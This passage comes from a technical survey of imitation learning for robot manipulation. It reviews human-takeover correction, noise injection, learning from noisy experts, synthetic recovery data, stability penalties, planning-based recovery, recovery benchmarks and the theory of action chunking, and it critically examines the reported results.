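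Human takeover works only if people can spot danger and react in time. A driver has a second or so to notice a drifting car, but a robot inserting a peg can jam it within a few commands.

### Going back before going on

*RaC* requires an operator who takes over to bring the robot back to a familiar earlier state and then complete the current subtask from there, whereas operators usually try to finish the job from wherever the robot is. If a peg jammed, for example, the operator would lift it clear of the hole, line it up again and insert it. The episode ends as soon as the subtask is complete.

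The first rule relies on recovery being easier to learn than the task. A peg can start another attempt from many places above the hole, but it fits in only one place. A policy that can return to a good starting position can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 94% for p = 0.6 and k = 3. This assumes that recovery always works and that the attempts are independent, since a policy that fails the same way each time gains nothing from retrying.

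The second rule saves effort because if the policy continued after the human's help, it would enter the next subtask from a state it might never reach alone, and labels from there would be less useful.

*RaC* tested the method on two arms with three long tasks, including putting a shirt on a hanger and hanging it on a rack. After six rounds and five hours of training data, the policy hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% with 5,345 demonstrations, which *RaC* estimates at 89 hours. With only 60 trials, the newer policy's true success rate could be from about 66% to 87%, so the two systems succeed roughly equally often. The difference in data is large, but the robots and policies also differ, and the five hours exclude the time operators spent watching the policy work.

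In a more informative comparison, on the same robot, the new method needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations to reach the same performance on the shirt task, and it also beat HG-DAgger. In a simulated assembly task, operators who followed the first rule recorded one to two frames of correction for each frame of recovery, compared with three to ten without the rule. Ending the episode after each intervention also improved results.

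*RaC* also reports that policies from later rounds make more recoveries and succeed more often, and likens this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. This correlation does not establish that the extra recoveries cause the higher success rate, because later policies have also trained on more data, which could raise success on its own.

### Calibrating noise to the policy's mistakes

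*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (September 2026) combines human takeover with noise injection. The expert intervenes as in HG-DAgger, without added noise. Software then scatters new starting points around the recorded trajectory and generates a smooth path back to it from each one.

The amount of scatter should match the policy's errors. As with DART, a measured difference can also mean that the expert and the policy chose different good actions, so the method keeps the policy near the expert's route while measuring. It takes the expert's recorded action chunk, adds some noise and lets a diffusion policy remove it. With little noise, the result stays close to the expert's actions, while with a lot of noise it becomes the policy's own choice. Let s be the noise's share of the variance, from 0 to 1. A simple model of expert and policy pulling in different directions predicts that the robot settles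 at a distance

x(s) = W · s / (s + r(1 − s))

from the expert's path, where r is how strongly the expert pulls relative to the policy. The method runs 13 such mixtures in simulation, fits W and r, and reads off W as the error of the unguided policy at s = 1. It then scales the noise to that size:

Σ = ‖W‖² · Σ̂ / tr Σ̂

This is DART's formula with its guess α replaced by the measurement T‖W‖². As in DART, Σ̂ describes the directions of the policy's errors.

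In the main test, a simulated arm with three joints had to reach a target through clutter. A path planner served as the expert. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five repeats of the whole process. The noise level is in multiples of a joint's typical movement per step.

| Noise around interventions | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HG-DAgger) | 79.9 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 87.3 |
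| 2 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 85.1 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| 4 | 82.7 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 87.7 | 89.2 |
| 8 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 86.1 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 83.2 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Calibrated | 82.0 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 89.3 |

Behavior cloning alone scored 68.0%, so the interventions brought most of the improvement, and calibrated noise added 2.8 points on average.

The best noise level fell as the policy improved. In all five repeats, it was between 8 and 16 in the first round and between 2 and 4 by the fourth. Noise of 16 eventually did worse than no noise. A weak policy strays far and needs data on recovering from distant states, which a better policy no longer visits.

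The calibrated noise does not seem to follow this decline. The measured W stayed about the same from round to round, giving noise of around 4 to 5 per joint. That level is good overall, but it's too low for the first round and perhaps a little high for the fourth. Calibration does remove the need to try out several levels.

In a second, photorealistic simulation, an arm had to reach a lever in an engine room. It succeeded 58% of the time with cloning, 57% and 58% after two rounds of HG-DAgger, and 69% and 63% with calibrated noise. The standard errors are 4 to 6 points, so the gain from noise is uncertain. Most failures were collisions within the first second, which left little time for corrections in HG-DAgger. No human operated either robot. Recovery motions are also easy to generate here because the actions are joint positions and the arm moves through free space. A slipped object would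 need a different kind of recovery.

### When the expert makes mistakes too

So far, the learner has tried to copy whatever the expert does. Sriraman and colleagues consider an expert that makes random mistakes, which the learner should not copy. At each step, the expert takes the right action with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν:

π_η = (1 − η) · π\* + η · ν

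The learner sees only the noisy expert π_η, but has to match the reward of the clean expert π\*. The expert's mistakes affect both the recorded actions and the actions carried out, whereas injected noise affects only the actions carried out.

Recordings are a poor source here because a run contains no mistakes with probability of only about (1 − η)ᵀ. For η = 0.05 and T = 100, that is 0.6% of runs. Suppose a mistake leads permanently away from the states that the clean expert visits. Then only this 0.6% shows what to do near the end of a good run. The bound reflects this. For a deterministic clean expert, the squared Hellinger distance between clean expert and learner is at most a constant times

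(1 + η) · (1 − η)^(−T−2) · (squared distance between their noisy versions)

The factor in front is about 200 for T = 100 and 33,000 for T = 200. This exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner is given η and ν. If the expert can undo its mistakes, as when it steers a drifting peg back to the center, good states keep appearing in the data and the problem should be much milder.

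When the expert labels the states that the learner visits, a wrong answer affects only one label, because the learner's action determines the next state. The factor becomes (1 + η) / (1 − η)², or 1.16 for η = 0.05, whatever the horizon. The distance now compares the noisy expert's answers in these states with the learner's predictions plus the same noise.

If the clean expert is deterministic, the learner doesn't need to know the noise. Let ρ be the highest probability of any action under ν. The right action appears with probability at least 1 − η, and each wrong one with probability at most ηρ. The right action is therefore the most likely answer as long as η(1 + ρ) < 1, and the number of rounds needed does not depend on T. For stochastic experts, Sriraman and colleagues give an algorithm for known noise whose number of rounds grows with T².

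### On-policy distillation

Sriraman and colleagues' main application is language models, where a stronger model, the teacher, is used to train a weaker one, the student. In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates a text and the teacher scores each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. This is DAgger's idea with the teacher model as the expert. The usual version samples the student's tokens at random. In their version, NAIL, the student always generates its most likely token, as it would when deployed.

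One experiment trained small models to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write down each running total. With η = 0.2, the teacher's text became random after its first mistake, so only about 0.3% of its demonstrations were fully correct. Models trained by cloning or ordinary on-policy distillation learned nothing, while those trained with either variant of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. With a noiseless teacher, models learned fastest by cloning, as the horizon-free theory would suggest.

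Ordinary distillation failed because the experiment defined the teacher to give random labels once the student's text contained a mistake. A student that sampled its tokens kept making small mistakes, so it stopped getting useful labels. Interaction with the expert helps only if the expert can give good labels in the states that the learner reaches.

The other experiment used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a teacher of 1 billion parameters and a student of 270 million. At its normal sampling temperature, the teacher solved 60% of the problems. The noisy teacher was the same model sampled at temperature 4, which is random enough to turn its answers into gibberish and lower its score to 0%. With the normal teacher, all interactive methods clearly beat cloning, and the best students reached about 40%. With the noisy teacher, cloning and ordinary distillation scored zero.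 The NAIL variant that uses the teacher's probabilities improved on the untrained student's 9%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the other variant, which learns from sampled teacher tokens, did too.

A teacher that scores 0% can still help because a higher temperature flattens its probabilities without changing their order, so the best token still ranks first. A human operator provides one action at a time, without a ranking, so this result is weak evidence about learning from clumsy people.

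### Interaction or a single round of data collection

The methods place different demands on the expert and on the system.

| Method | States that get labels | What the expert must do | What the system must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | Near the expert's path | Perform the task while disturbed | Smooth dynamics that the expert can stabilize |
| DAgger | All states the policy reaches | Know the right action without being in control | Runs by poor early policies |
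| Human takeover | States from the takeover until the handback | Notice trouble and recover | Enough time to react |
| Policy-Calibrated DAgger | Near recorded interventions | Same as human takeover | A simulator and an easy way back to the path |

Interaction has no guaranteed advantage when the expert is reliable, the learner can represent the expert's policy, actions are discrete, and there is enough varied data. It helps more if the learner sees less than the expert or if the expert makes lasting mistakes. If the expert is a program that can easily label any state, DAgger is attractive even when the benefit is small. With human experts, takeover is usually more realistic.

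Collecting states from the policy's own runs also helps with action noise. If a motor lags or a cable pulls the arm to one side, the runs include the effect, and nobody has to model it. Injected Gaussian noise would not reproduce a constant pull. However, the states collected this way reflect one robot in one condition and one series of policies. A worn joint or a new network may lead to different states and require more rounds with the expert. Ordinary demonstrations with injected noise depend less on the policy, so several networks can train on the same recordings.

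## Learning to recover without further help from the expert

In noise injection and human takeover, the expert supplies the correct action for each unfamiliar state. Without the expert, the correction must come from another source. Guo and colleagues alter the recorded actions in their worst-case training, but this is not enough because it adds no disturbed states. Researchers have tried five other sources.

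| Source of the correction | When it acts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A dynamics model fitted to the demonstrations | Before training | Dynamics that vary smoothly near the recorded states |
| A physics simulator | Before training | Realistic contact and friction, and a test for success |
| A stability condition on the policy | During training | The robot's equations of motion |
| A planner | During deployment | A dynamics model and time to compute |
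| A new teacher that starts from the policy's own failures | Between rounds of training | Rollouts and a way to return to a failed state |

### Working backward from demonstrated states

A recorded step consists of a state x, an action u and the next state x'. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CCIL*, use these steps to train a network h that predicts the change in state, so that x' ≈ x + h(x, u). They then pick a demonstrated state as the target and solve for a nearby state x̃ from which a known action leads there. They do this in two ways:

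- *BackTrack* keeps the recorded action and solves x̃ + h(x̃, u) = x. The state x̃ is one from which the expert's action u would lead to x.
- *DisturbedAction* adds a small random Δ to the action and solves x̃ + h(x̃, u + Δ) = x'. The state x̃ is an alternative starting point for the same step.

Behavior cloning trains on the new pairs together with the demonstrations. Suppose the operator moves the peg 2 mm straight down, and Δ is 2 mm to the left. The altered action moves the peg 2 mm down and 2 mm left, so it reaches the same next position if the peg starts 2 mm further right. From this pair, the policy learns to move left when the peg is too far right.

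The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the model. For the system x' = 1.1x + u and a model of the form x' = αx + βu, DisturbedAction produces pairs that follow u = −(α/β)x. With the correct values α = 1.1 and β = 1, a policy trained on these pairs cancels any deviation in one step. If α is correct but β is 0.5, half its true value, the policy overcorrects with u = −2.2x, and deviations grow by 10% and change sign at each step. Demonstrations that contain only x = 0 and u = 0 don't determine α or β, so the method relies on some natural variation in the recordings.

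Ke and colleagues justify using the model outside the demonstrations by assuming that the dynamics are locally continuous. Suppose the model is off by at most ε at a recorded state, and x̃ lies a distance d away. Between these two states, the true change in state varies by at most K₁d and the model's prediction by at most K₂d. The model's error at x̃ is therefore at most

ε + (K₁ + K₂)d

To keep K₂ small, training penalizes the model when small random shifts in a recorded state change its output too much. The algorithm also discards any x̃ beyond a chosen distance.

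On a simulated pendulum, Ke and colleagues calculated an error bound of about 0.065 and measured an average error of 0.024. The calculation uses a distance of 0.005 between x̃ and the recorded state. If these figures are in the same units, the typical correction left the pendulum further from the expert's path than it started. The policy still did better than plain cloning, so the corrections may have been in roughly the right direction.

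Contact breaks the continuity assumption. Just above the rim of the hole, moving the peg down and to the left would drive it into solid metal. Successful insertions probably don't include this collision, so a model trained on them would predict that the peg moves freely. When Ke and colleagues made the pendulum bounce off invisible walls, their method still helped, but less.

They also tested eight walking and manipulation tasks with a little Gaussian noise in both observations and actions. The table compares their method's scores with those of a simpler one that adds noise to the recorded states but leaves the actions unchanged. The expert acted without noise.

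| Task | Behavior cloning | Noisy states | CCIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,984 | 1,564 | 2,631 | 3,234 |
| Walker | 1,923 | 2,893 | 3,538 | 4,592 |
| Ant | 2,965 | 3,777 | 3,338 | 3,880 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,309 | 8,469 | 8,757 | 12,135 |
| Pulling a coffee cup | 3,553 | 3,073 | 4,168 | 4,410 |
| Pressing a button | 3,693 | 3,663 | 3,775 | 3,896 |
| Pushing a coffee cup | 1,288 | 2,551 | 2,484 | 4,488 |
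| Closing a drawer | 3,247 | 4,227 | 4,145 | 4,329 |

The computed corrections beat plain cloning on every task, though some gains were small compared with the spread between training runs. The simpler method matched or beat them on three tasks, including two that involved pushing an object. On those tasks, the dynamics model apparently added little.

### Testing recoveries in a physics simulator

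A simulator that includes contact can check whether a recovery works. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, start with one human demonstration of a two-armed robot turning a large cardboard box or passing a bar. Their procedure, PGDG, shifts the demonstration to suit different starting positions of the object. For each starting position, it then repeats four steps:

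1. It draws random variations of the whole motion, runs them in the simulator and keeps those that complete the task.
2. It scores each run by its distance from the demonstration. The best runs stray far enough to be informative but not so far that most similar runs fail.
3. It selects a varied subset, so that the data don't contain many copies of one recovery.
4. It centers the next round of random variations on the selected runs.

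At the end, the method takes the states furthest from the demonstration and searches for better actions there, checking in the simulator that the rest of the run still succeeds.

The table gives success rates in percent over 40 simulated runs per figure.

| Task | Shifted demonstrations only | With generated recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the box, roll | 45 | 78 |
| Turning the box, pitch | 38 | 93 |
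| Turning the box, yaw | 70 | 97 |
| Passing a bar | 68 | 90 |

The gain was largest for the pitch task, a flip that takes less than half a second. Shifting the demonstration preserves its timing, but a small change in the box's position alters when the hands touch it. On the real robot, success at this task rose from 35% to 82%. The data also raised the average success of GR00T, a large pretrained policy, from 46% to 77%.

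Errors in the simulator now limit the method. On the real robot, most failures happened because the box slipped. Dai and colleagues attribute the slipping to the simulator treating the cardboard as rigid, while the real box dents where the hands press it. The dents change the direction of the contact forces and reduce the effective friction. A recovery that passes every check in simulation can therefore still fail on the real robot.

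The labels are also less clean than those from noise injection, because PGDG stores the actions the robot executed. When a run strays and returns, the policy learns both movements, and the final search replaces actions in only a few of the most distant states. The simulated tests used the same ranges of starting position, mass and friction as the data generation, so they provide little evidence about disturbances outside those ranges.

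### Penalizing policies that amplify deviations

Instead of adding data, one can change the training loss so that it favors policies that correct deviations. Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, split the state into the robot's own state x and the state y of its environment, such as the position of the hole. In continuous time, x changes at a rate f(x, u) and y at a rate g(x, y, u), where u = π(x, y). Let e_x and e_y be small deviations from a demonstrated state. To first order, they change at the rates

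ė_x = (f_x + f_u π_x) e_x + f_u π_y e_y

ė_y = (g_x + g_u π_x) e_x + (g_y + g_u π_y) e_y

where subscripts on f, g and π denote derivatives. The four coefficients form a matrix A. Each eigenvalue of A belongs to a pattern of deviation, which grows if the eigenvalue's real part is positive and shrinks if it is negative. Small deviations therefore die out if all the real parts are negative. The training loss adds a penalty for positive ones:

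L(θ) = Σ [‖u − π_θ(x, y)‖² + λ Σᵢ max(0, Re σᵢ)]

The first sum runs over the demonstrations, σᵢ are the eigenvalues of A at each demonstrated state, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the one-variable example, the penalty reduces the clone's deviations without any recovery data. In continuous time, the system is ẋ = 0.1x + u, so the policy u = −kx gives A = 0.1 − k. The clone with k = 0 fits the demonstrations perfectly but incurs a penalty, so training raises k. The penalty reaches zero at k = 0.1, where deviations neither grow nor shrink. With this k in the original step-by-step version, a constant error of 0.01 per step adds up to 0.5 after 50 steps, compared with 11.6 for the clone and 0.02 for the expert. This large improvement over the clone comes from knowing the dynamics.

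Negative eigenvalues are also a weaker guarantee than incremental stability with small constants. Suppose A has −1 in both diagonal entries, 100 in the upper right and 0 in the lower left. Both eigenvalues are −1, yet an initial deviation of 0.01 in the second variable makes the first deviate by up to 0.37 before both deviations decay. A also changes along a trajectory, so deviations can grow even if its eigenvalues are negative at every point. At the moment of contact, the derivatives in A may not exist.

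When g is unknown, as it often is, Mehta and colleagues penalize the positive eigenvalues of f_x + f_u π_x and the size of f_u π_y, neither of which depends on g. The second penalty makes the policy respond less to its environment, which keeps the robot from going wrong in an unfamiliar one. But a policy for inserting a peg has to respond to the position of the hole, so the weights of the penalties must balance these two needs.

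In a simulated quadrotor task with Gaussian action noise at test time, the stability penalty succeeded more often with fewer demonstrations than plain cloning or DART. Mehta and colleagues also had ten people teach a robot arm to play air hockey against the far wall, then trained policies on 15, 60 or 120 seconds of each person's data, using the version without g. At all three amounts, the penalized policies made more successful hits in a row than the cloned ones. With all 1,200 seconds of pooled data, the two methods did about equally well, so in this task the penalty mainly reduced the data required.

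Shen, Peng and Huang (2025), in *Denoising-based Contractive Imitation Learning*, propose a method, DeCIL, that needs neither the equations of motion nor eigenvalues. One network predicts the next state from the current one. A second network receives the current state and the next state with added noise, and learns to output the clean next state and the expert's action. For small noise η with standard deviation σ, its loss on the state is about

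E‖Jη‖² = σ²‖J‖²

where J is the derivative of its output with respect to the noisy input. Minimizing the loss therefore makes the network less sensitive to errors in the predicted state. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that deviations shrink.

The one-variable example shows a gap in the argument. If the demonstrations contain only zeros, both networks can fit them by always outputting 0, which for the second means always choosing u = 0. The predicted state then returns to 0 from anywhere, but the real deviation still grows by 10% per step. Shen and colleagues connect the predicted and real states by bounding the action error, but the training data limit that error only near the demonstrations.

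Their experiments add noise to the state. The table shows rewards for three manipulation tasks.

| Task | State noise | Behavior cloning | Stable-BC | DeCIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | None | 3,317 | 3,130 | 2,984 |
| Pressing a button | 0.002 | 1,266 | 1,249 | 1,862 |
| Closing a drawer | None | 4,253 | 4,248 | 4,378 |
| Closing a drawer | 0.002 | 824 | 927 | 4,002 |
| Pulling a coffee cup | None | 2,765 | 2,655 | 2,150 |
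| Pulling a coffee cup | 0.002 | 2,502 | 2,392 | 2,366 |

Denoising helped a lot with the drawer, somewhat with the button, and not with the cup. The stability penalty made little difference on any of the three tasks, although it did best in a simulated driving task with few state variables. Shen and colleagues argue that the penalty needs an accurate dynamics model and scales poorly to states with many variables.

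### Planning a way back during deployment

A robot can also look for a correction when it needs one. Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues (2023), in *Get Back Here*, combine a cloned policy with a planner that steers back to demonstrated states. Their algorithm, POIR, trains 27 copies of the policy and of a dynamics model on the demonstrations. At each step, it

1. takes the actions that the cloned policies propose and adds Gaussian noise to them,
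2. uses the dynamics models to predict 4,000 trajectories, each five steps long,
3. scores each predicted state by its closeness to the nearest demonstrated state,
4. executes the first action of the best trajectory and plans again.

A robot could score well on closeness to demonstrated states by staying where it is, so closeness alone doesn't complete a task. The cloned policy's proposals move the task forward, and without them success fell to 0% in every experiment.

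Cideron and colleagues trained on 200 human demonstrations for each of three simulated tasks: lifting a cube, putting a can in a bin, and placing a square nut on a rod. They compared the planner with a policy that averages the outputs of the 27 clones. In one set of tests, they increased the spread of the arm's starting position from 0.02 to 0.4, which let the arm start at either side of the table. On the can task, the planner led by 20 to 30 percentage points at a spread of 0.1. After another 500,000 steps of practice improved its dynamics model, the planner led by about 50 points at a spread of 0.4 on both the can and cube tasks. That much practice would take about seven hours at 20 commands a second.

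Other tests added Gaussian noise to every action. At a noise level of 0.1, the planner led by 25 to 35 points on the can task and by nearly 15 on the nut task, where the two methods had been equal without noise. These comparisons don't include the expert under noise, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss was avoidable.

The planner also retried failed grasps. The cloned policy often closed the gripper, missed the object and continued as if it were holding it. The planner could detect that an empty gripper in that position was unlike the demonstrated states, and retrying brought it closer to them. It replans at every step, so it can also replace a plan based on a wrong prediction after the next observation. But a model trained only on successful grasps may keep predicting that the same bad grasp will work.

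Comparing each predicted state with all demonstrated states slowed control to 5 commands a second. Distances between camera images are also hard to interpret, because a slipped peg changes few pixels. Cideron and colleagues used object positions from the simulator and did not test a real robot.

*VLA-Corrector* (2026) describes a simpler system for policies that follow written instructions. The system checks the stage of the task and prompts the policy to recover when something has gone wrong. On the standard LIBERO tasks, the success rate rose from 70.9% without assistance to 80.2% with a learned check and 82.6% with rule-based checks that read the simulator's state. The prompts also helped under action noise and when objects moved. However, a prompt can only trigger a recovery that the policy can already perform.

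### Practice with a different teacher

In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision*, Zhang (2026) replaces the human in DAgger-style correction with an AI agent that runs on GPT-6.1 Sol. The agent inspects camera images, computes target positions and writes short programs to move a simulated arm. It supplies recoveries only during data collection, so the trained policy runs without the agent.

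In each round of training, the current policy first attempts a set of tasks. An auditing model reviews each failed run and picks a state, before or after the mistake, where a correction would be useful. The simulator restores that state, and the agent makes a repair, such as getting a firm grip on a dropped bowl. The policy then takes over for up to 60 actions. If it makes progress and maintains it for ten more actions, the system accepts the repair. If it drops the bowl again, the simulator returns to the end of the agent's repair, and the agent continues from there. The length of each demonstration therefore depends on what the policy can already do.

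A separate model then grades every action in the accepted repairs, and training uses only stretches of good actions. Unlike training on the executed actions in PGDG, this avoids teaching the agent's own detours.

In the main experiment, the policy π0 failed in 67 of 300 training scenes on LIBERO's goal suite. The system obtained 27 accepted repairs from these failures, and about 2,100 of the actions in those repairs passed the grading. The resulting examples made up 4% of the training set. The table compares further training with and without them. In a smaller experiment, a recurrent network was trained to pick up a can and put it in a bin.

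| Policy | Before | More training on original data | More training with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, ten tasks | 77 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Recurrent network, can task | 91 of 130 | 102 of 130 | 112 of 130 |

Both training conditions used 2,000 additional updates. On the can task, more than half of the improvement came from further training on the original data, so comparing the final policy only with its starting point would overstate how much the repairs helped.

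The evidence is suggestive but limited. For π0, the repairs turned 18 failures into successes and 8 successes into failures, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.076). For the recurrent network, the counts were 16 and 6 (p = 0.05 by the same test). Each experiment had one training run and one round, so neither shows that repeating the process keeps helping. Zhang also chose the initial π0 policy using the 100 scenes that appear in the results. The experiments measured success from ordinary starts, which doesn't directly show whether the policies recover better.

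The agent acts in the same simulator as the policy, so it avoids the errors about contact that a separate dynamics model could introduce. Returning to a failed state is the difficult part. The simulator does this by replaying all earlier actions, but a real robot cannot put a cup back exactly as it was while sliding off the table. Simulated time also stops while the agent chooses an action, whereas a real cup would keep falling.

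### Starting from another policy's mistake

Two benchmarks from September 2026 test recovery separately from ordinary success. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,000 states in which a run had gone wrong, half from LIBERO and half from RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. The benchmark recreates each state by replaying the actions that led to it, then lets the tested policy try to finish the task.

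Most of the LIBERO states come from action noise. For up to 150 steps, uniform noise as large as a full-scale command disturbs the gripper's movement in each direction. The noise stops before the tested policy takes over, so a failure means the policy cannot handle the state it starts from.

| Policy on LIBERO | Success from ordinary starts (%) | Success from states gone wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
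| π0.5 | 94.2 | 64.4 |
| Fast-WAM | 96.8 | 54.0 |
| UnifoLM | 98.8 | 48.0 |

The ranking reverses among these three. Li and colleagues kept only states from which four reference policies succeeded in 10% to 90% of trials, so the exact recovery rates depend on that choice and don't estimate how often a policy recovers from a typical mistake. But the choice ensures that every state was solvable, which many tests of action noise cannot show.

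A policy can often recover from a state in which another policy failed. In RoboTwin, policies recovered from states taken from their own failed runs in only 15% to 20% of trials, whereas the best other policy succeeded in 58% to 70%. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because every state came from a run that its own policy had failed. On LIBERO, choosing the best of six policies for each state would give a success rate of 92%, although this figure is somewhat too high because the best policy is chosen after seeing the results.

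Li and colleagues used these differences to train a correction policy on recoveries by other policies. The correction policy controls the robot for 30 steps and then returns control to π0.5. This raised the recovery rate from 64.4% to 71.2%, while rewinding the simulation by 30 steps instead raised it to 74.0%. Adding a monitor that decides when to intervene increased these rates to 75.5% and 77.0% respectively, but with 200 states tested, gains of 3 or 4 points could be due to chance. Rewinding is easy in a simulator, but a real robot that retraces its movements doesn't restore an object it has knocked over.

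*LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 2,178 failures by what recovery requires. The table shows success rates averaged over six policies, in percent. LIBERO-100 is a larger collection that includes the long tasks.

| What the robot has to do | Spatial suite | Object suite | Goal suite | LIBERO-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the failed action | 24 | 38 | 47 | 23 |
| Adapt to an object that has moved slightly | 10 | 35 | 27 | 15 |
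| Restore the object before continuing | 11 | 24 | 6 | 13 |
| Clear away something else that blocks the task | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Even repeating a failed action usually didn't work, and clearing an obstruction almost never did. The results for individual policies need some caution because π0 and OpenVLA-OFT have identical rates, to a tenth of a point, in 7 of 16 categories, including all four on LIBERO-100. Such a match is unlikely for two separately trained models and may be a copying error.

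Liu and colleagues also added 3,184 human recovery demonstrations to the training data. This raised GR00T's average recovery rate from 17.8% to 21.2% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 23.0% to 25.4%. Success from ordinary starts barely changed, from 86.5% to 87.2% for GR00T and from 97.1% to 96.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA-OFT had little room to improve, but GR00T failed in more than one run in eight.

Zhang's repairs may have helped more because they started from the trained policy's own failures and ended only when that policy could continue, whereas Liu and colleagues took their failures from several models. This explanation fits the finding that different policies fail in different states, but the two experiments also used different policies and tasks, so the cause is uncertain.

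The time limit may also hide some recoveries. According to *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), a common limit of 520 steps for LIBERO's long tasks is only 15 steps more than the longest demonstration. Liu and colleagues use the same limit. A policy that misses a grasp and tries again could run out of time, and the benchmark would count this as a failure to recover.

Also giving the policy the first image of the run raised OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate from 23.0% to 26.8%, about as much as the recovery demonstrations did. That image shows where things were before the mistake and, unlike a history of recent actions, contains no actions for the policy to copy. Recovery rates also fell as policies executed more actions between observations, and were lower with chunks of 32 actions than with chunks of 4.

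## Executing several actions per observation

On the LIBERO-RECOVER benchmark, policies recovered less often when they executed more actions between observations. Yet almost every recent large robot policy executes actions in chunks, because this usually raises success. On LIBERO-90, a suite of 90 simulated household tasks, Lazzati and colleagues raised a policy's success rate from 68.9% to 89.2% by executing ten actions per observation instead of one.

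### One step of a chunked rollout

The *prediction length* ℓ is the number of actions that the policy predicts from one observation. The *executed length* k is the number that the robot carries out before the next observation, and it can be anything from 1 to ℓ. With ℓ = 20 and k = 10,

1. the policy receives observation o₁ and predicts the actions u₁ to u₂₀,
2. the robot executes u₁ to u₁₀ without a new observation, which takes half a second at 20 commands a second,
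3. the policy discards u₁₁ to u₂₀, receives o₁₁ and predicts u₁₁ to u₃₀ afresh.

Suppose something knocks the peg 1 mm to the left during u₂. With k = 1, the policy can start correcting with u₃. With k = 10, the robot first executes eight more actions that were meant for the old position.

Less feedback should therefore make a policy more fragile. Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bidirectional Decoding* that it is unclear how chunking could reduce compounding error when the robot cannot correct deviations within a chunk. Part of the answer is that feedback helps only if the policy responds to it correctly. A cloned policy can respond to an unfamiliar state by pushing the robot further off course, and longer chunks give it fewer chances to do so.

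### Why chunks can stabilize a learner

Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking prevents compounding error when the system is open-loop stable. They treat a chunked policy as an ordinary policy π̂ combined with a model f̂ of the dynamics. The chunk consists of the actions that π̂ would take if the system followed f̂ from the observed state. (A real network does this only implicitly.)

Their Theorem 1 assumes that the true dynamics f are incrementally stable with constants C and ρ, that π̂ is stable on its own model f̂ with the same constants, and that a policy's action changes at most L times as fast as the state. If k exceeds a threshold of the form ln(polynomial in C and L) / ln(1/ρ), then

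trajectory error ≤ constant × on-expert error

and the constant does not depend on the horizon T. The model f̂ doesn't have to resemble f.

To see why, compare two runs that are a distance d apart at the start of a chunk. The simulated runs converge, so the planned actions at step i differ by at most LCρ^(i−1)d. The real system also damps differences in state and action. After k steps, the distance is at most

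(Cρᵏ + kLC²ρ^(k−1)) · d

When k is large enough, the exponential decay outweighs the factor k, and every chunk brings the runs closer together. With C = 1 and ρ = L = 0.5, the factor in front of d falls below 1 at k = 2. With C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, that takes 52 steps. Zhang and colleagues describe the required chunks as short, but this depends on the constants.

Chunking also works on the pair of systems for which every smooth, memoryless policy failed. Suppose the learner has copied expert B, and its implicit model is system B, but it runs in system A. With k = 1, it multiplies the deviation p by 2.3 at every step. A longer chunk begins with the same mistake, but its later actions are planned as if the first had removed p. They therefore don't respond to p, and system A's own stability damps the deviation.

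| Executed length k | Change in p per chunk | Change in p over 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2.3 | × 5 · 10²¹ |
| 5 | × 3.0 | × 600,000 |
| 10 | × 1.8 | × 40 |
| 15 | × 0.89 | × 0.62 |
| 20 | × 0.38 | × 0.06 |

The opposite mistake, acting like expert A in system B, is harmless when k is at least 11. Chunks of 15 actions are therefore safe in both systems. Predicting 15 actions and executing only the first would not help, because the robot would repeat the harmful response at every step.

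### Tests with and without open-loop stability

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a precise simulated task from the robomimic benchmark in which an arm assembles a small frame and hangs a tool on it. The expert was a trained network that chose each action from the full current state, so the demonstrations contained no human pauses or hidden information. The learners differed only in how many actions they predicted. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while prediction length mattered much less. This is evidence against the idea that chunking helps mainly because predicting many actions teaches the network better features.

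On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, chunking severely hurt performance. The robot's actions are joint torques, and no controller tracks a target position. If an early action leaves the body in the wrong posture, the rest of the chunk applies torques meant for a different one. In the unstable system x' = 1.1x + u, a deviation left uncorrected for ten steps grows to 2.6 times its original size.

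Robot arms usually avoid this problem because their low-level controller tracks commanded gripper positions, an arrangement called end-effector control. In the simulators that Lazzati and colleagues used, this controller runs at 500 Hz, or 25 times per policy action. A chunk is thus open-loop only with respect to the camera and the network, because the controller still uses the joint sensors to correct the arm's motion. If two arms start 1 cm apart and receive the same target positions, they end up in nearly the same place.

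With displacement commands, however, the two arms stay 1 cm apart. Because the difference doesn't shrink, Theorem 1 doesn't strictly apply. The robomimic and LIBERO data use displacement commands, so open-loop stability can't fully explain why chunking helps there.

### Acting on an old observation

When a policy acts on the current state, deviations can double at every step even if neither the dynamics nor the policy amplifies differences in its inputs. Lazzati and colleagues make the same assumption of no amplification about chunked policies, and it covers displacement commands.

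In a chunk, every action depends on the deviation d at the time of the last observation, however far the robot has drifted since. If the policy error is at most ε, each action adds at most d + ε. After k steps, the deviation is at most

d + k(d + ε) = (k + 1)d + kε

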